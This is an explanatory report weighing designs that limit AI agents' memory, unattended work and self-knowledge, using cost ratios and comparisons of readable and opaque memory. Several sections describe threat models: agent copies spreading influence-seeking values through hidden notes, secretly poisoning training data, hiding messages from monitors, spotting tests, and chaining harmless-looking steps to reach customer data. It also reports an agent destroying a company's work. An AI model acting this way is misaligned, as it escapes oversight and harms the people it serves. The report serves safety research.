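# Low-cost designs for restricting AI memory and autonomy

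## What would be restricted, and why not withhold it altogether?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it edit files, run programs and send messages. Developers are also giving agents the ability to carry information from one session into the next, to work unsupervised for long stretches, and to know something about what they are and the circumstances in which they run. All three abilities make an agent more useful, but they also make it harder to test before release and harder to correct afterwards. This is why we look at designs that limit these abilities without removing them.

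Suppose an assistant maintains a company's software for a month. In the first week, it finds that the nightly tests fail whenever the billing service restarts, and it makes a note. When the failure returns in the third week, the note saves it a morning's work. At night and over weekends, it works through a long queue of repairs, many of which depend on earlier ones. An engineer who had to start each repair by hand would finish far fewer. The assistant also knows that it may change the test server but not the live one, and that it tends to misread dates in the older code, so it asks for help when it needs to.

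The note is an example of **long-term memory**, which is information a system stores in one session or task and uses in later ones. The assistant's work over nights and weekends is **long unattended work**. Its knowledge of its permissions and weak spots is **task-specific self-knowledge**, the facts about itself that the job requires. A model may also have **general self-knowledge**, a wider understanding of its training, testing, oversight and deployment, but it is much less obvious that maintaining billing software requires this.

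Four designs restrict these abilities:

1. *Readable memory.* The system keeps its long-term memory as ordinary text, which a person can inspect and change.
2. *Scoped or expiring memory.* The system can use an item only within a set area, such as one project, topic or user, or it deletes the item after a set time or event. A reset is more drastic and returns the whole memory to an earlier or empty state.
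3. *Sign-off points.* At planned places in a long task the system stops and waits for a person's approval.
4. *Self-knowledge limited to the task.* The model has the facts about itself that the job calls for and as little as possible of the wider picture.

The risks are of two kinds, and the evidence for them differs greatly. The first is everyday failures that people can count, such as an out-of-date note, a detail from one client's project that turns up in another's, or an unwanted action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent that destroyed a software company's work in July 2025, which its users had not anticipated. The second and larger fear is that an agent's values will shift over months of use until it works against the people it serves, but the support for this is mostly argument.

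### Where an agent keeps what it learns

A model's context window is the text it can take in at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the files it has opened. Knoche (2026), in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, compares having a window of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to remembering a 300-page book perfectly. All of it is lost when the session ends. Knoche likens this loss to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories and can hold a conversation but forms no new memories. Such patients rely on diaries and whiteboards, and most agents rely on written notes in much the same way. ChatGPT and Claude summarise past conversations into a profile that they load at the start of the next one, and coding agents reread a file of project notes.

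An AI system can also store memories in forms other than text. As a model reads, it turns text into long lists of numbers, called internal states, which a system can save and feed back later without turning them into words. Learning can also change the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and normally stay fixed after release. Knoche describes Titans, a Google Research design with a memory module that adjusts its own weights as it reads. An unexpected input produces a large error signal, and the module stores the input by making a small correction to its weights. According to Knoche, no frontier model learned through its weights in this way at the start of 2026. This is difficult partly because of cost. Providers save money by running many users' requests together through one shared set of weights, and they would lose that saving if each user had a separate set.

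*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls these three forms token-level, latent and parametric memory. Ordinary text is token-level memory. Internal states and weights are opaque memory, which people cannot read directly. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company uses opaque memory. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asked companies to disclose whether their agents' shared memories take the form of internal states.

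Hu and colleagues also give a compact formal description. Let $M_t$ be the agent's memory at step $t$. A formation operation $F$ picks out of recent events $\phi_t$ (tool outputs, partial plans, feedback) whatever looks worth keeping. An evolution operation $E$ merges this into the store, settles conflicts and discards what has little use. A retrieval operation $R$ fetches whatever bears on the present observation $o_t$ and the task $Q$, and the agent's policy $\pi$ chooses an action:

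$$M_{t+1} = E(F(M_t, \phi_t)), \qquad m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

Short-term and long-term memory can share one store here. An item counts as long-term once the agent retrieves it in a later task. The notation also shows which part of the memory system each restriction affects. Readability constrains the form of $M$. Scope limits $R$, so a note still exists but the agent cannot fetch it from outside the note's project. Expiry is part of $E$, and a reset replaces the current $M$ with an earlier one. Weight changes fit this notation less well, because the learning is then inside $\pi$ and there is no separate store to open, divide or prune. A developer can still go back to an earlier copy of the weights, but that discards everything the model has learned since.

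### What each ability does to a safety method

Developers test a model, fix the problems they find and release it, assuming that the model in use is the one they tested. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, explains why memory undermines this assumption even if the weights stay the same. An agent relies on its beliefs about the world to apply its goals, and memory adds beliefs. A child who learns where meat comes from may become vegetarian without adopting a new principle. Herd's example for an AI is an agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest to people, then concludes that "people" includes some animals or some AIs and stores that conclusion in memory. It now applies the same stated values very differently. Knoche similarly argues that a model that reliably refuses a request while frozen may stop refusing once it has learned to classify the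 request differently.

In 2025, Herd had little evidence beyond anecdotes, such as ChatGPT sessions that produced claims of self-awareness and of a wish to survive. He said he had not tried to reproduce them. Researchers later measured how stored experience affects safety.

Long unattended work also makes reviewing actions one at a time less effective. Suppose that on day 3 the maintenance assistant creates an account with broad permissions to repair a backup job. On day 11 it shortens how long the system keeps logs, because a disk is full. On day 20 it moves customer records to a server that the new account can reach. Each step looks like ordinary maintenance when reviewed alone, but together, whether by design or by carelessness, they give a powerful account access to customer data while leaving little trace of its activity.

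Some harms can result from a single step. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes two examples. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an erroneous software release sent over four million orders to market in 45 minutes. Both changes got through ordinary controls. A sign-off point on a software task therefore has to show the reviewer the accumulated steps and come before the irreversible one.

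One reason to restrict self-knowledge is that a test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Casper and colleagues report that models can now often detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. Google DeepMind rests part of its safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro on missing self-knowledge. It argues that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness (roughly, general self-knowledge) to do severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other. Barrett and colleagues dispute the claim about stealth, citing the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital cases as counterexamples. They also object that situational awareness makes for a better product, so the developer will be working to build it into its models even though the safety argument depends on its absence.

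### How a rare disposition could spread

Herd's argument concerns a single agent that learns. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research (2025) considers many copies of a model that read from and write to one long-term memory throughout a deployment.

The argument starts with a model that behaves well in nearly all contexts. In a few, a copy objects to something, which in Mallen's example is how the company handles the welfare of its AIs. Usually little follows, but occasionally the copy tries to win over later copies by leaving a striking note in the shared store, in a form people cannot read. Some later copies retrieve the note, act on it and add notes of their own. Any memorable idea could spread this way, but a value that concerns long-term influence also gives the copy that holds it a reason to pass it on, unlike a preference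 for tidy code. Over many rounds of writing and reading, influence-seeking values should therefore spread better than others, and Mallen argues that many such values are dangerous. Copies may end up pursuing power consistently across contexts, for instance by secretly poisoning the training data of future models.

Audits before release could miss all this because the disposition was rare or absent then. An auditor might be able to build a synthetic memory as large as the real one, but could hardly reproduce the long chain of events that determines which notes survive, since a deployment runs at a far larger scale than any auditing budget allows.

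Mallen called the risk "currently speculative". He knew of no clear example and could not say in what medium the values would spread. The nearest thing to evidence since then is a phenomenon that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Subramani, Arike, Terry and colleagues, 2026) takes from the writer Adele Lopez, in which chatbot personas persuade users to call them up in further chats and to post prompts from which other people can revive them. The personas do spread in a sense, through people, but this does not test the most important step, which is whether influence-seeking values would win out inside a memory store.

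Mallen's countermeasures include several designs examined here, among them separate memory banks, periodic deletion or reset, and readable text. But he names other measures as the ones that might remove much of the risk with only minor drawbacks: using the model itself to look for trouble, repeating audits during deployment, and monitoring with a copy that has no access to the memory. He warns that readable text "may be uncompetitive" and that a model might hide a message in innocent-looking prose. Mallen is one of the people most worried about memory, and he did not assume that the restrictions examined here have only minor drawbacks, so this still needs to be shown.

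### Who moves last

Subramani and colleagues describe the problem more generally in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. By continual learning, they mean that an agent undergoes persistent updates during deployment. Safety measures have so far had what they call the last-mover advantage, because developers chose a model's training data, shaped its behavior, audited it and then froze it. If the model keeps learning on the job, the last changes come from its work, where the lessons aren't chosen with safety in mind. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people who become less honest about their time when their employers reward billable hours.

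Long-term memory undermines auditing. Automated tools such as Petri can put a model through thousands of scenarios, but they test it without the months of memory it will later accumulate. Long-term memory also undermines filtering of training data. Casper and colleagues cite a result in which removing text on biological hazards from the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to later retraining in that subject than the alternatives did. But an agent that remembers what it reads can learn the missing material on the job, and a malicious user could supply it piece by piece so that no single piece looks alarming.

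How severe these risks are depends on the form of memory. Subramani and colleagues think they are all much more severe when learning is opaque and can take the model arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. When memory is stored as text, a filter can examine what the agent kept, and they are cautiously optimistic that ordinary audits will suffice if the changes also stay within bounds. They note that text is worse in one respect, because an agent whose whole character is stored in a few files is easy to copy without stealing any weights.

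### The price of leaving an ability out

The simplest remedy would be to withhold the abilities, or at least one of them for a time. Casper and colleagues give a reason to think that withholding one might be enough. They classify AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain, and a robotic lawn mower is autonomous, but both are easy to control. Systems that combine all three properties are the hardest to control. Memory, unattended work and self-knowledge are different properties, but the same reasoning seems to apply. An assistant that remembers everything and works for an hour beside an engineer is a smaller problem than one that has the same memory, works alone for a month and has a good idea of when it is unobserved.

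Delay also gives researchers time to repair their methods. If models gain memory while their tasks are still short, and audits then start to mislead, researchers have a fair idea of the cause and can fix the audits before tasks get longer. If all the new abilities arrive in one release, researchers have several broken methods and no easy way to trace the causes. However, Mallen expects research on countermeasures to be considerably more productive once models make real use of long-term memory. Researchers can't study an ability that no model has, so the case for delay is stronger for wide release than for laboratory use.

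Withholding memory altogether, however, would make an AI less useful and more expensive to run. Herd compares such an AI to a capable employee who can't form new memories. The employee could do simple office work from written instructions, but every odd case would need another instruction, and they would forget a quick tip ("watch that these two fields aren't reversed") by the next day. The company would also pay for the same reasoning again each time a problem came back. Knoche compares the potential gain from memory with the $200,000 or more that companies pay a single senior engineer, and thinks it could justify even the cost of maintaining separate weights for one firm. Withholding the other abilities altogether looks no better. Without any self-knowledge, the maintenance assistant would lack the information about which server it may touch, and without unattended work, it would need an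 engineer present all month.

Withholding memory altogether would also give up some safety benefits. Subramani and colleagues point out that plain-text memory gives monitors more to read, and that an agent that remembers its past actions can account for them better, provided it is honest. They also expect developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, to release agents that learn without limits. If those agents prove much more capable, companies that had planned to restrict their own will face pressure to follow. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for limiting hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. They also observe that very many tasks do not need a state-of-the-art model. Presumably many do not need a long memory either, and restricting it for those tasks would lose almost nothing.

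Partial restriction tries to keep most of the value while removing much of the risk. The obstacle Herd identified is that the learning that shifts an agent's values is hard to separate from the learning that makes it good at its job. A note about which folder the reports go in and a note that AI agents are a kind of person enter the memory store by the same route. Limits on scope, expiry dates and sign-off points don't distinguish between the two, and readable memory helps only if somebody reads it. These restrictions are therefore crude, and whether one is worthwhile depends on how many useful notes it loses for each dangerous one it stops.

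## How can usefulness lost per unit of risk reduced be measured?

Weighing useful notes lost against dangerous notes stopped takes measurements of both usefulness and risk, on a system with the restriction and on the same system without it. Call the less restricted system the baseline, with usefulness $U_0$ and risk $K_0$, and let $U_1$ and $K_1$ be the values for the restricted system. The **cost ratio** is then

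$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{U_0 - U_1}{K_0 - K_1}$$

When a restriction lowers both usefulness and risk, a smaller ratio of usefulness lost to risk reduced is better. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* uses the inverse ratio, ranking safety measures by how much risk each removes per unit of usefulness lost. A developer who will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness gets the most safety by starting at the top of that ranking. However, developers may not choose this way. A developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will tend to adopt whatever satisfies them, so a good ratio doesn't guarantee that a measure will be adopted.

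### Choosing the measures

For the maintenance assistant, usefulness could be the share of repairs it finishes, the time they take or the effort users must put in, including the hours engineers spend reviewing its work. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, suggested counting the extra computing needed to recover the lost performance, which converts easily into money. If the safer model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the other model, it costs 100% more. Redwood Research sometimes uses speed, so a safety measure might be rated as equivalent to slowing all the developer's work by 20%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how complex a method is to implement, because developers are less likely to adopt a complicated one.

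Risk could be measured as the frequency of failures, their severity, or the expected harm, which is the sum of each failure's probability times its severity. Frequency is the easiest to measure, but it gives a misfiled note the same weight as a deleted database. PersistBench, a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, measures both usefulness and risk.

The length of the test also affects the result. The assistant's note from the first week becomes useful only in the third, so in a one-day test almost any restriction on memory would seem to cause no loss of usefulness. A one-day test would also miss any risk that takes months to build up.

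### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company can release its assistant unrestricted or in one of four restricted versions. It has scored all five on scales where the unrestricted version scores 100.

| Design | Usefulness | Risk | Cost ratio against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 100 | – |
| A | 98 | 70 | 0.07 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 0.25 |
| C | 85 | 65 | 0.43 |
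| D | 101 | 90 | −0.10 |

B is both more useful and less risky than C, so it is the better choice however much someone values safety. Economists say B *dominates* C. D dominates the baseline in the same way. A restriction could improve on the baseline in both respects if, for example, it stopped the assistant from using irrelevant old notes in new work.

B's ratio of 0.25 is an average over the whole distance from the baseline. A removes 30 points of risk and loses two points of usefulness. Moving from A to B removes only ten more points of risk and loses another eight points of usefulness, so the *incremental* ratio for that step is 0.8. A company that looked only at the last column of the table could easily give up too much usefulness for the added risk reduction.

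Health economists have used such ratios for decades. Their incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings, usually in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health. NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost, tells analysts in its 2026 manual to compare each treatment with the alternatives and to take account of dominance. (In this field an "average" ratio usually means something narrower, a ratio that sets the baseline's cost and effect to zero, as the course material *Decision Analysis and Economic Evaluation* explains.)

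A vaccine study, *Optimization of Elderly Influenza and Pneumococcal Immunization Programs in Beijing, China*, describes the procedure for options that exclude one another. Analysts put the options in order, drop the dominated ones and compare each remaining option with the one before it. They also drop an option for extended dominance, which means that moving to it costs more per unit of benefit than moving from it to the next option. Anyone willing to pay for the first move should also make the second. In the invented example, the baseline and C drop out. Moving from D to A gives up 0.15 points of usefulness per point of risk reduced, and moving from A to B gives up 0.8. A company willing to give up at most 0.5 points of usefulness per point of risk reduced should stop at A.

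*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) shows the same pattern in real measurements. It compared five increasingly strict policies on how agents may use tools, over 225 runs. Under the three loosest policies, agents completed 35.6% of tasks and the policies prevented nothing. The fourth policy raised the prevention rate to 59.7% but cut task success to 13.3%, and the strictest raised prevention to 68.1% and cut success to 6.7%. Moving from the third policy to the fourth lost 0.37 percentage points of task success for each point of prevention gained, while moving from the fourth to the fifth lost 0.79, about twice as much. The ratio is undefined for the second and third policies because they changed neither quantity.

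Dominance also occurs in practice. *DreamGuard* (2026) tested seven guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's actions as it works. With no guardrail, the agent scored 18.75% on safety and 94.23% on usefulness. With the DreamGuard guardrail, it scored 72.92% and 90.38%, and with another, SafePred, it scored 41.67% and 67.31%. DreamGuard therefore dominates SafePred, and it lost 0.07 points of usefulness per point of safety gained. But the test had only 48 unsafe and 52 benign runs, and the loss of usefulness amounts to two runs, so one run more or fewer would change that ratio by half.

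### Negative ratios

D's ratio of −0.10 can't be ranked against other negative ratios. Suppose design E is as useful as D, at 101, but lowers risk to 80. E is better, yet its ratio of −0.05 is closer to zero. Design F, with usefulness of 105 and risk of 90, is also better than D, but its ratio of −0.5 is further from zero. *Generating, Presenting, and Interpreting Cost-Effectiveness Results in the Context of Uncertainty* (Bilcke and Beutels, 2022) describes the same problem in medicine, where larger savings move a negative ratio away from zero and larger health gains move it closer.

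*Economic evaluation* (Abbott, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) warns that the minus sign can mislead. A design that scored 99 on usefulness and 110 on risk would be less useful and riskier than the baseline, yet its ratio would also be −0.10. Positive ratios can mislead in a similar way. Loosening the assistant's controls until it scored 102 and 130 would give 0.07, the same ratio as design A, but the company would gain two points of usefulness and add 30 points of risk. The differences in usefulness and risk should therefore always appear beside the ratio.

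Health economists have an alternative that avoids these problems. They choose a value $\lambda$ for one unit of benefit and calculate the net benefit. Here $\lambda$ is the number of points of usefulness that someone would give up to remove one point of risk:

$$\text{net benefit} = \lambda\,(K_0 - K_1) - (U_0 - U_1)$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, A scores 13, B scores 10, D scores 6 and C scores 2.5. At $\lambda = 1$, B scores 30 and A scores 28. Paulden (2020), in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit*, calls reporting ICERs unnecessary. But someone has to choose $\lambda$ to calculate net benefit. NICE has analysts present net benefits at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. The ratio of usefulness lost to risk reduced at least lets readers apply their own $\lambda$.

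### What a single number can hide

Expected harm is a mean, and a mean can hide rare catastrophes. Suppose one design causes one unit of harm on every task, while another causes none on 99 tasks in 100 and 100 units on the remaining one. The expected harm is one unit per task for both, but most people would be much more worried by the second. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, deal with this by using the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed result that a risk-averse user would consider as good as the gamble. Written for harm $h$, with $b > 0$ as the degree of risk aversion, their version is

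$$\frac{1}{b}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\,b h}\right]$$

With $b = 0.05$, the steady design still counts as one unit and the other as about 18. Choosing $b$ requires judging how much worse a disaster is than many small losses.

Dong and colleagues also showed that training can make agents more harmful when it ignores rare cases. They wrote 1,295 tasks in which every request is harmless but a hidden hazard is present in about 12% of runs. An agent can check for the hazard first, with a small penalty each time. GRPO, a common training method that maximises the average reward, taught agents to skip the check. After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small model, caused harm in 99.7% of hazardous runs, up from 91.6%, while its completion rate in safe runs rose from 96.7% to 99.7%. TAP, a method that gives most weight to the worst runs, reduced harm to 66.5% with completion at 99.0%. Harm remained high,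 but it was 33.2 percentage points lower than with GRPO, while completion was only 0.7 points lower.

In the same experiment, whether TAP reduces usefulness depends on the baseline, meaning the system the developer would otherwise have released. For another model, OLMo-3-7B, TAP reduced harm from the untrained model's 84.8% to 81.6% and raised completion from 88.2% to 94.1%. GRPO reached 98.9% completion, but with 99.3% harm. Compared with GRPO, TAP lowered completion by 4.8 points and harm by 17.7 points, a loss of 0.27 points of completion per point of harm reduced.

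Researchers sometimes have to build a baseline because none exists. To measure what models lose through safety training, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) took finished models and altered their weights to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The altered models stand in for models that never had safety training, but may differ from them. Abbott and colleagues advise comparing a treatment with what patients would otherwise get. By that standard, the baseline for a memory restriction is the product the company would ship without it, which may already have some limits.

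Different kinds of risk also have no common unit. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents in a company stay within their authority, and found that a single joint score made very different agents look alike. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Carbon did no substantive harm on any task, and their failures included reading things before they had permission. Two versions of the Doubao-Seed model did substantive harm in 35.9% and 32.8% of cases. A company could decide how many premature reads equal one unauthorised change, but it couldn't get that number from the benchmark.

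The problem is worse for everyday failures and value drift, because nobody has measured drift and its $K_0$ is a guess. If the ten extra points of risk that B removes beyond A all came from a guess about drift, the 0.8 would be eight measured points of lost usefulness divided by ten guessed points of risk. The two kinds of risk need separate ratios, and the one for drift should often be reported as "unknown".

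Developers can't simply add up the effects of several restrictions. Suppose the company installs A and B together. A alone leaves 70% of the risk and B alone leaves 60%, so if they work independently, $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ of the risk remains. If B already stops everything that A stops, 60% remains, and if they stop entirely different failures, 30% remains. In the independent case, adding B to A removes 28 points of risk, compared with the 40 that B removes alone. If B still reduces usefulness by ten points, its ratio of usefulness lost to risk reduced rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

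In medicine, evaluating treatments separately or together can change the decision. *Decision Making for Healthcare Resource Allocation* (Dakin and Gray, 2018) gives the example of statins and blood pressure drugs. Each cuts heart attacks and strokes by a percentage, so whichever is added second prevents fewer of them. Compared with no treatment, statins cost £13,541 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and blood pressure drugs cost £16,119. Separate decisions would approve both at a limit of £20,000 per QALY. But adding the blood pressure drug for patients already on statins costs £54,760 per QALY, so the better choice is the statin alone.

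Agents that rewrite their own memories and tools may break the independence assumption in a more dangerous way. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* how one poisoned memory can corrupt the data an agent learns from, making it less able to detect the next poisoned memory. Two safeguards that depend on the agent's judgement could then fail together.

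### Does safety have to cost capability?

AI researchers usually call this the **alignment tax**, meaning what is given up to make a system act as people intend. It corresponds to the numerator of the cost ratio and leaves out how much risk is reduced. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the related "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance stays level or rises. Under that definition, a restriction like D has a tax of zero, and its benefit to the product isn't counted.

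Leike divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. He thinks even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can switch easily. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than its rivals had, and the rivals became more popular, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and do not compete for customers.

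With some measures, a trade-off between safety and usefulness seems hard to avoid. Testing uses staff and computers that could be improving the next model, and an agent that waits for approval finishes later. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), loosening the limit on how much risk an agent could take made it more useful but less safe with all four underlying models tested.

But alignment work can also improve a product. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) expresses hope for methods that make models both safer and so much more capable that every developer has to use them. A commenter objected that a technique invented for alignment may improve capability when somebody uses it for that purpose, which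 is different from safety itself improving capability. For a company choosing a design, this distinction matters less than whether the same version is both safer and more capable.

Some of the evidence that safety need not reduce usefulness is weaker than it looks. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that models with lower rates of unsafe behaviour also tended to complete more of their tasks (a rank correlation of −0.853 between unsafe behaviour and completion). But this compares different models, and a better model may well be both safer and more capable. The correlation therefore tells us little about what happens when a developer restricts a single model. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that safety and usefulness are not opposed because regulated companies will only deploy agents they can govern. This is a fair point about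 the baseline, since an agent that nobody will deploy has no usefulness to lose. But it applies only where the alternative is no agent at all, and the paper accepts that a system becomes less useful if it escalates too many decisions to people.

Experiments that change one model at a time are more convincing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents found methods for all ten that largely preserved general ability. Because the procedure disqualified any method that clearly lowered a capability score, the result shows that methods with little capability loss exist, but not how much capability a typical method loses. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces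 part of the capability loss from safety training to a technique that changes a model's whole response when only a few words decide whether it is safe, so at least that part is avoidable. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety reduces usefulness.

Another argument is that limiting how far ahead an AI plans would sacrifice almost no usefulness. An AI that could plan billions of years ahead might be very dangerous, but no customer today would pay more for it than for one with a far shorter horizon. Critics reply that nobody has shown how to impose such a limit, and that an AI with a three-month plan could still treat people as obstacles to it. Longer planning also remains valuable from minutes up to years, so developers would have a reason to keep extending the limit. The argument therefore shows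 only that little usefulness is lost, and a restriction that sacrifices no usefulness is still a poor one if it removes no risk.

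## Does readable memory perform worse than opaque memory?

To find the cost ratio of readable memory, we first need to know how much more useful a system would be if it stored its experience in a form people cannot read. The maintenance assistant's note about the billing service shows how the two forms work.

### One fact, stored in different ways

A text memory handles the note in four steps. After the session, a language model reads the transcript and *extracts* whatever looks worth keeping, writing it as a dated sentence: "3 March: the nightly tests fail whenever the billing service restarts." The system *stores* this sentence with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the tests fail again in the third week, the system embeds the new problem and *retrieves* the closest entries, perhaps 20 of them. It then *inserts* those entries into the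 prompt. The fact can get lost if the first model doesn't write it down, if the search doesn't return it, or if the assistant overlooks it among the other entries.

An opaque memory can store internal states instead of the sentence. According to Hu and colleagues, a separate module can generate these states, or the system can reuse or compress states that the model has already computed. *ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design. A frozen model reads the passage about the billing service and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The system keeps the last 20 vectors as the passage's content and uses the last of these as a key for finding it. In the third week, the system uses the assistant's own internal state as the search query. A small network sets how many vectors to use from each retrieved passage, from none to 20. The system then feeds those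 vectors to the assistant where a text memory would insert words.

The fact can also go into weights. Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, start with the extracted sentence and turn it into practice questions. Some ask for the fact in different words, some state it wrongly and call for a correction, and others ask about things the session never mentioned, so that the right answer is "I don't know". The researchers then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that belongs to one user. The model with the adapter, $\pi_\theta$, answers each question $q$ without notes. Training brings its choice of words closer to that of the original model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which has the notes $M$ in its prompt:

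$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid q, M)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

Here KL measures how far two probability distributions differ. Afterwards, the assistant can answer questions about the billing service with nothing in its prompt.

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, avoid retraining after every session. Their system compresses session $t$ into a block of numbers $s_t$ and blends it into a running memory $h$ of fixed size:

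$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot s_t$$

The gate $z_t$ contains values between 0 and 1 that set how much of each old number is kept. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. Another module turns $h_t$ into an adapter. By the third week, the billing fact is mixed with everything the assistant has done since.

### Head-to-head results

Feng and colleagues compared ElasticMem, an opaque memory, with seven text memories on questions about long conversations. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ElasticMem answered 83% correctly and the best text memory 43%. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores, the scores were 53% and 42%. However, Feng and colleagues trained the opaque systems on each task and describe no such training for the seven text systems. In a second experiment, they trained a text memory. It scored 68% on LoCoMo, one of the conversation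 tests, where the best of the seven had scored 42% and ElasticMem 84%. The trained text memory closed about three-fifths of the gap, and the remaining 16 points are a fairer estimate of opaque memory's advantage, although the two systems still differed in other ways.

Text memory outperformed memory stored in model weights in an earlier comparison, *Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B more than 13,000 statements about each user and asked questions that required combining several of them. For example, to say which city Alice's husband works in, the model had to work out who he is, whose department he leads and where that department is. With step-by-step reasoning, the best text retrieval method correctly answered 36% of the easier questions (two to six steps). Memory in weights alone did poorly with every reasoning method, and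 adding it to this text retrieval method reduced the score to 32% or 29%, depending on the training data.

The weight memory in that study was a weak baseline because it used ordinary fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own training method, using Qwen3.5-9B on HaluMem, a test in which each user has more than a hundred sessions. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 36.9%, and their method scored 59.9% with the same data. Three text memories scored between 47.8% and 51.9%.

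Other results depend on the task. Zhao and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B still followed a user's stated preference after other conversation. After 10 turns, a text memory called LightMem scored 81.3% and RPMem scored 69.8%. LightMem still led after 70 turns, but after 300 RPMem was slightly ahead, with 74.8% against 73.5%. On PERMA, a test of preferences that change across sessions, RPMem scored 85.5%, while the best text method, which put the whole history in the prompt, scored 72.5%. However, RPMem's gate had been trained on other users from the same test. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same score for both forms of memory on questions about documents. Qwen3-8B scored 54.7% when it read the full text and 54.6% with MemGen, an opaque memory.

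### Were the text baselines strong?

Many of the text baselines were weak. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested several text memories with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on LongMemEval, which has 500 questions about past chats. Mem0 scored 57.2% and A-Mem 67.2%. Both use a language model to rewrite conversations as notes, and Cai and colleagues found that Mem0 lost more of the evidence as sessions grew longer. Their own system, Threader, scored 90.6%. It keeps the original words, divides them by topic and searches them. Feng and colleagues and Zhang, Yang and colleagues both used Mem0 and A-Mem as baselines, but neither group compared its system with Threader. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also used a plain retrieval baseline, which scored only 16.4% with Qwen3-8B. The same model scored 54.7% when it read the documents whole, so this baseline is a poor stand-in for text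 memory.

Fang and colleagues chose a better baseline, the text system that had done best in HaluMem's own evaluation. They also tested the model with the benchmark's own correct notes in its prompt. It scored 64.0% with those notes, compared with 59.9% with memory in weights. Much of the text systems' deficit therefore came from poor note-taking, which developers can improve while keeping the notes readable.

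Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) points out that reported scores for the same memory system can be 58%, 66% or 92%, because researchers use different prompts and graders.

### Detail, compactness and speed

Supporters of opaque memory claim that it has advantages besides higher accuracy. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that internal states preserve detail that words lose, take up less space because they leave out words needed only for grammar, and save the time a model spends converting its states into words and back.

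The evidence on detail is mixed. ElasticMem's lead over trained text memory is consistent with its vectors carrying useful detail, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Weights are clearly worse than text for exact wording. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) notes that a text store can return the source word for word, while memory in weights struggles to reproduce it. Fang and colleagues found that their weight memory gradually lost older facts and sometimes produced made-up answers. On questions about things users had never mentioned, it answered correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for text retrieval.

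Opaque memory saves room in the prompt. In the conversation tests, ElasticMem used an average of 443 tokens per question, while the text systems used between 1,157 and 16,985. But text can also be compact. The text memory in *LazyMem* (2026) supplied only 213 tokens per question on LongMemEval, about 1/69 as many as ordinary retrieval of 50 entries. On disk, text is often smaller than vectors. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (2026) says that vectors are often harder to store than the text they replace, and that the saving comes from replacing images. One vector of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, takes as much space as about 8,000 characters of plain English.

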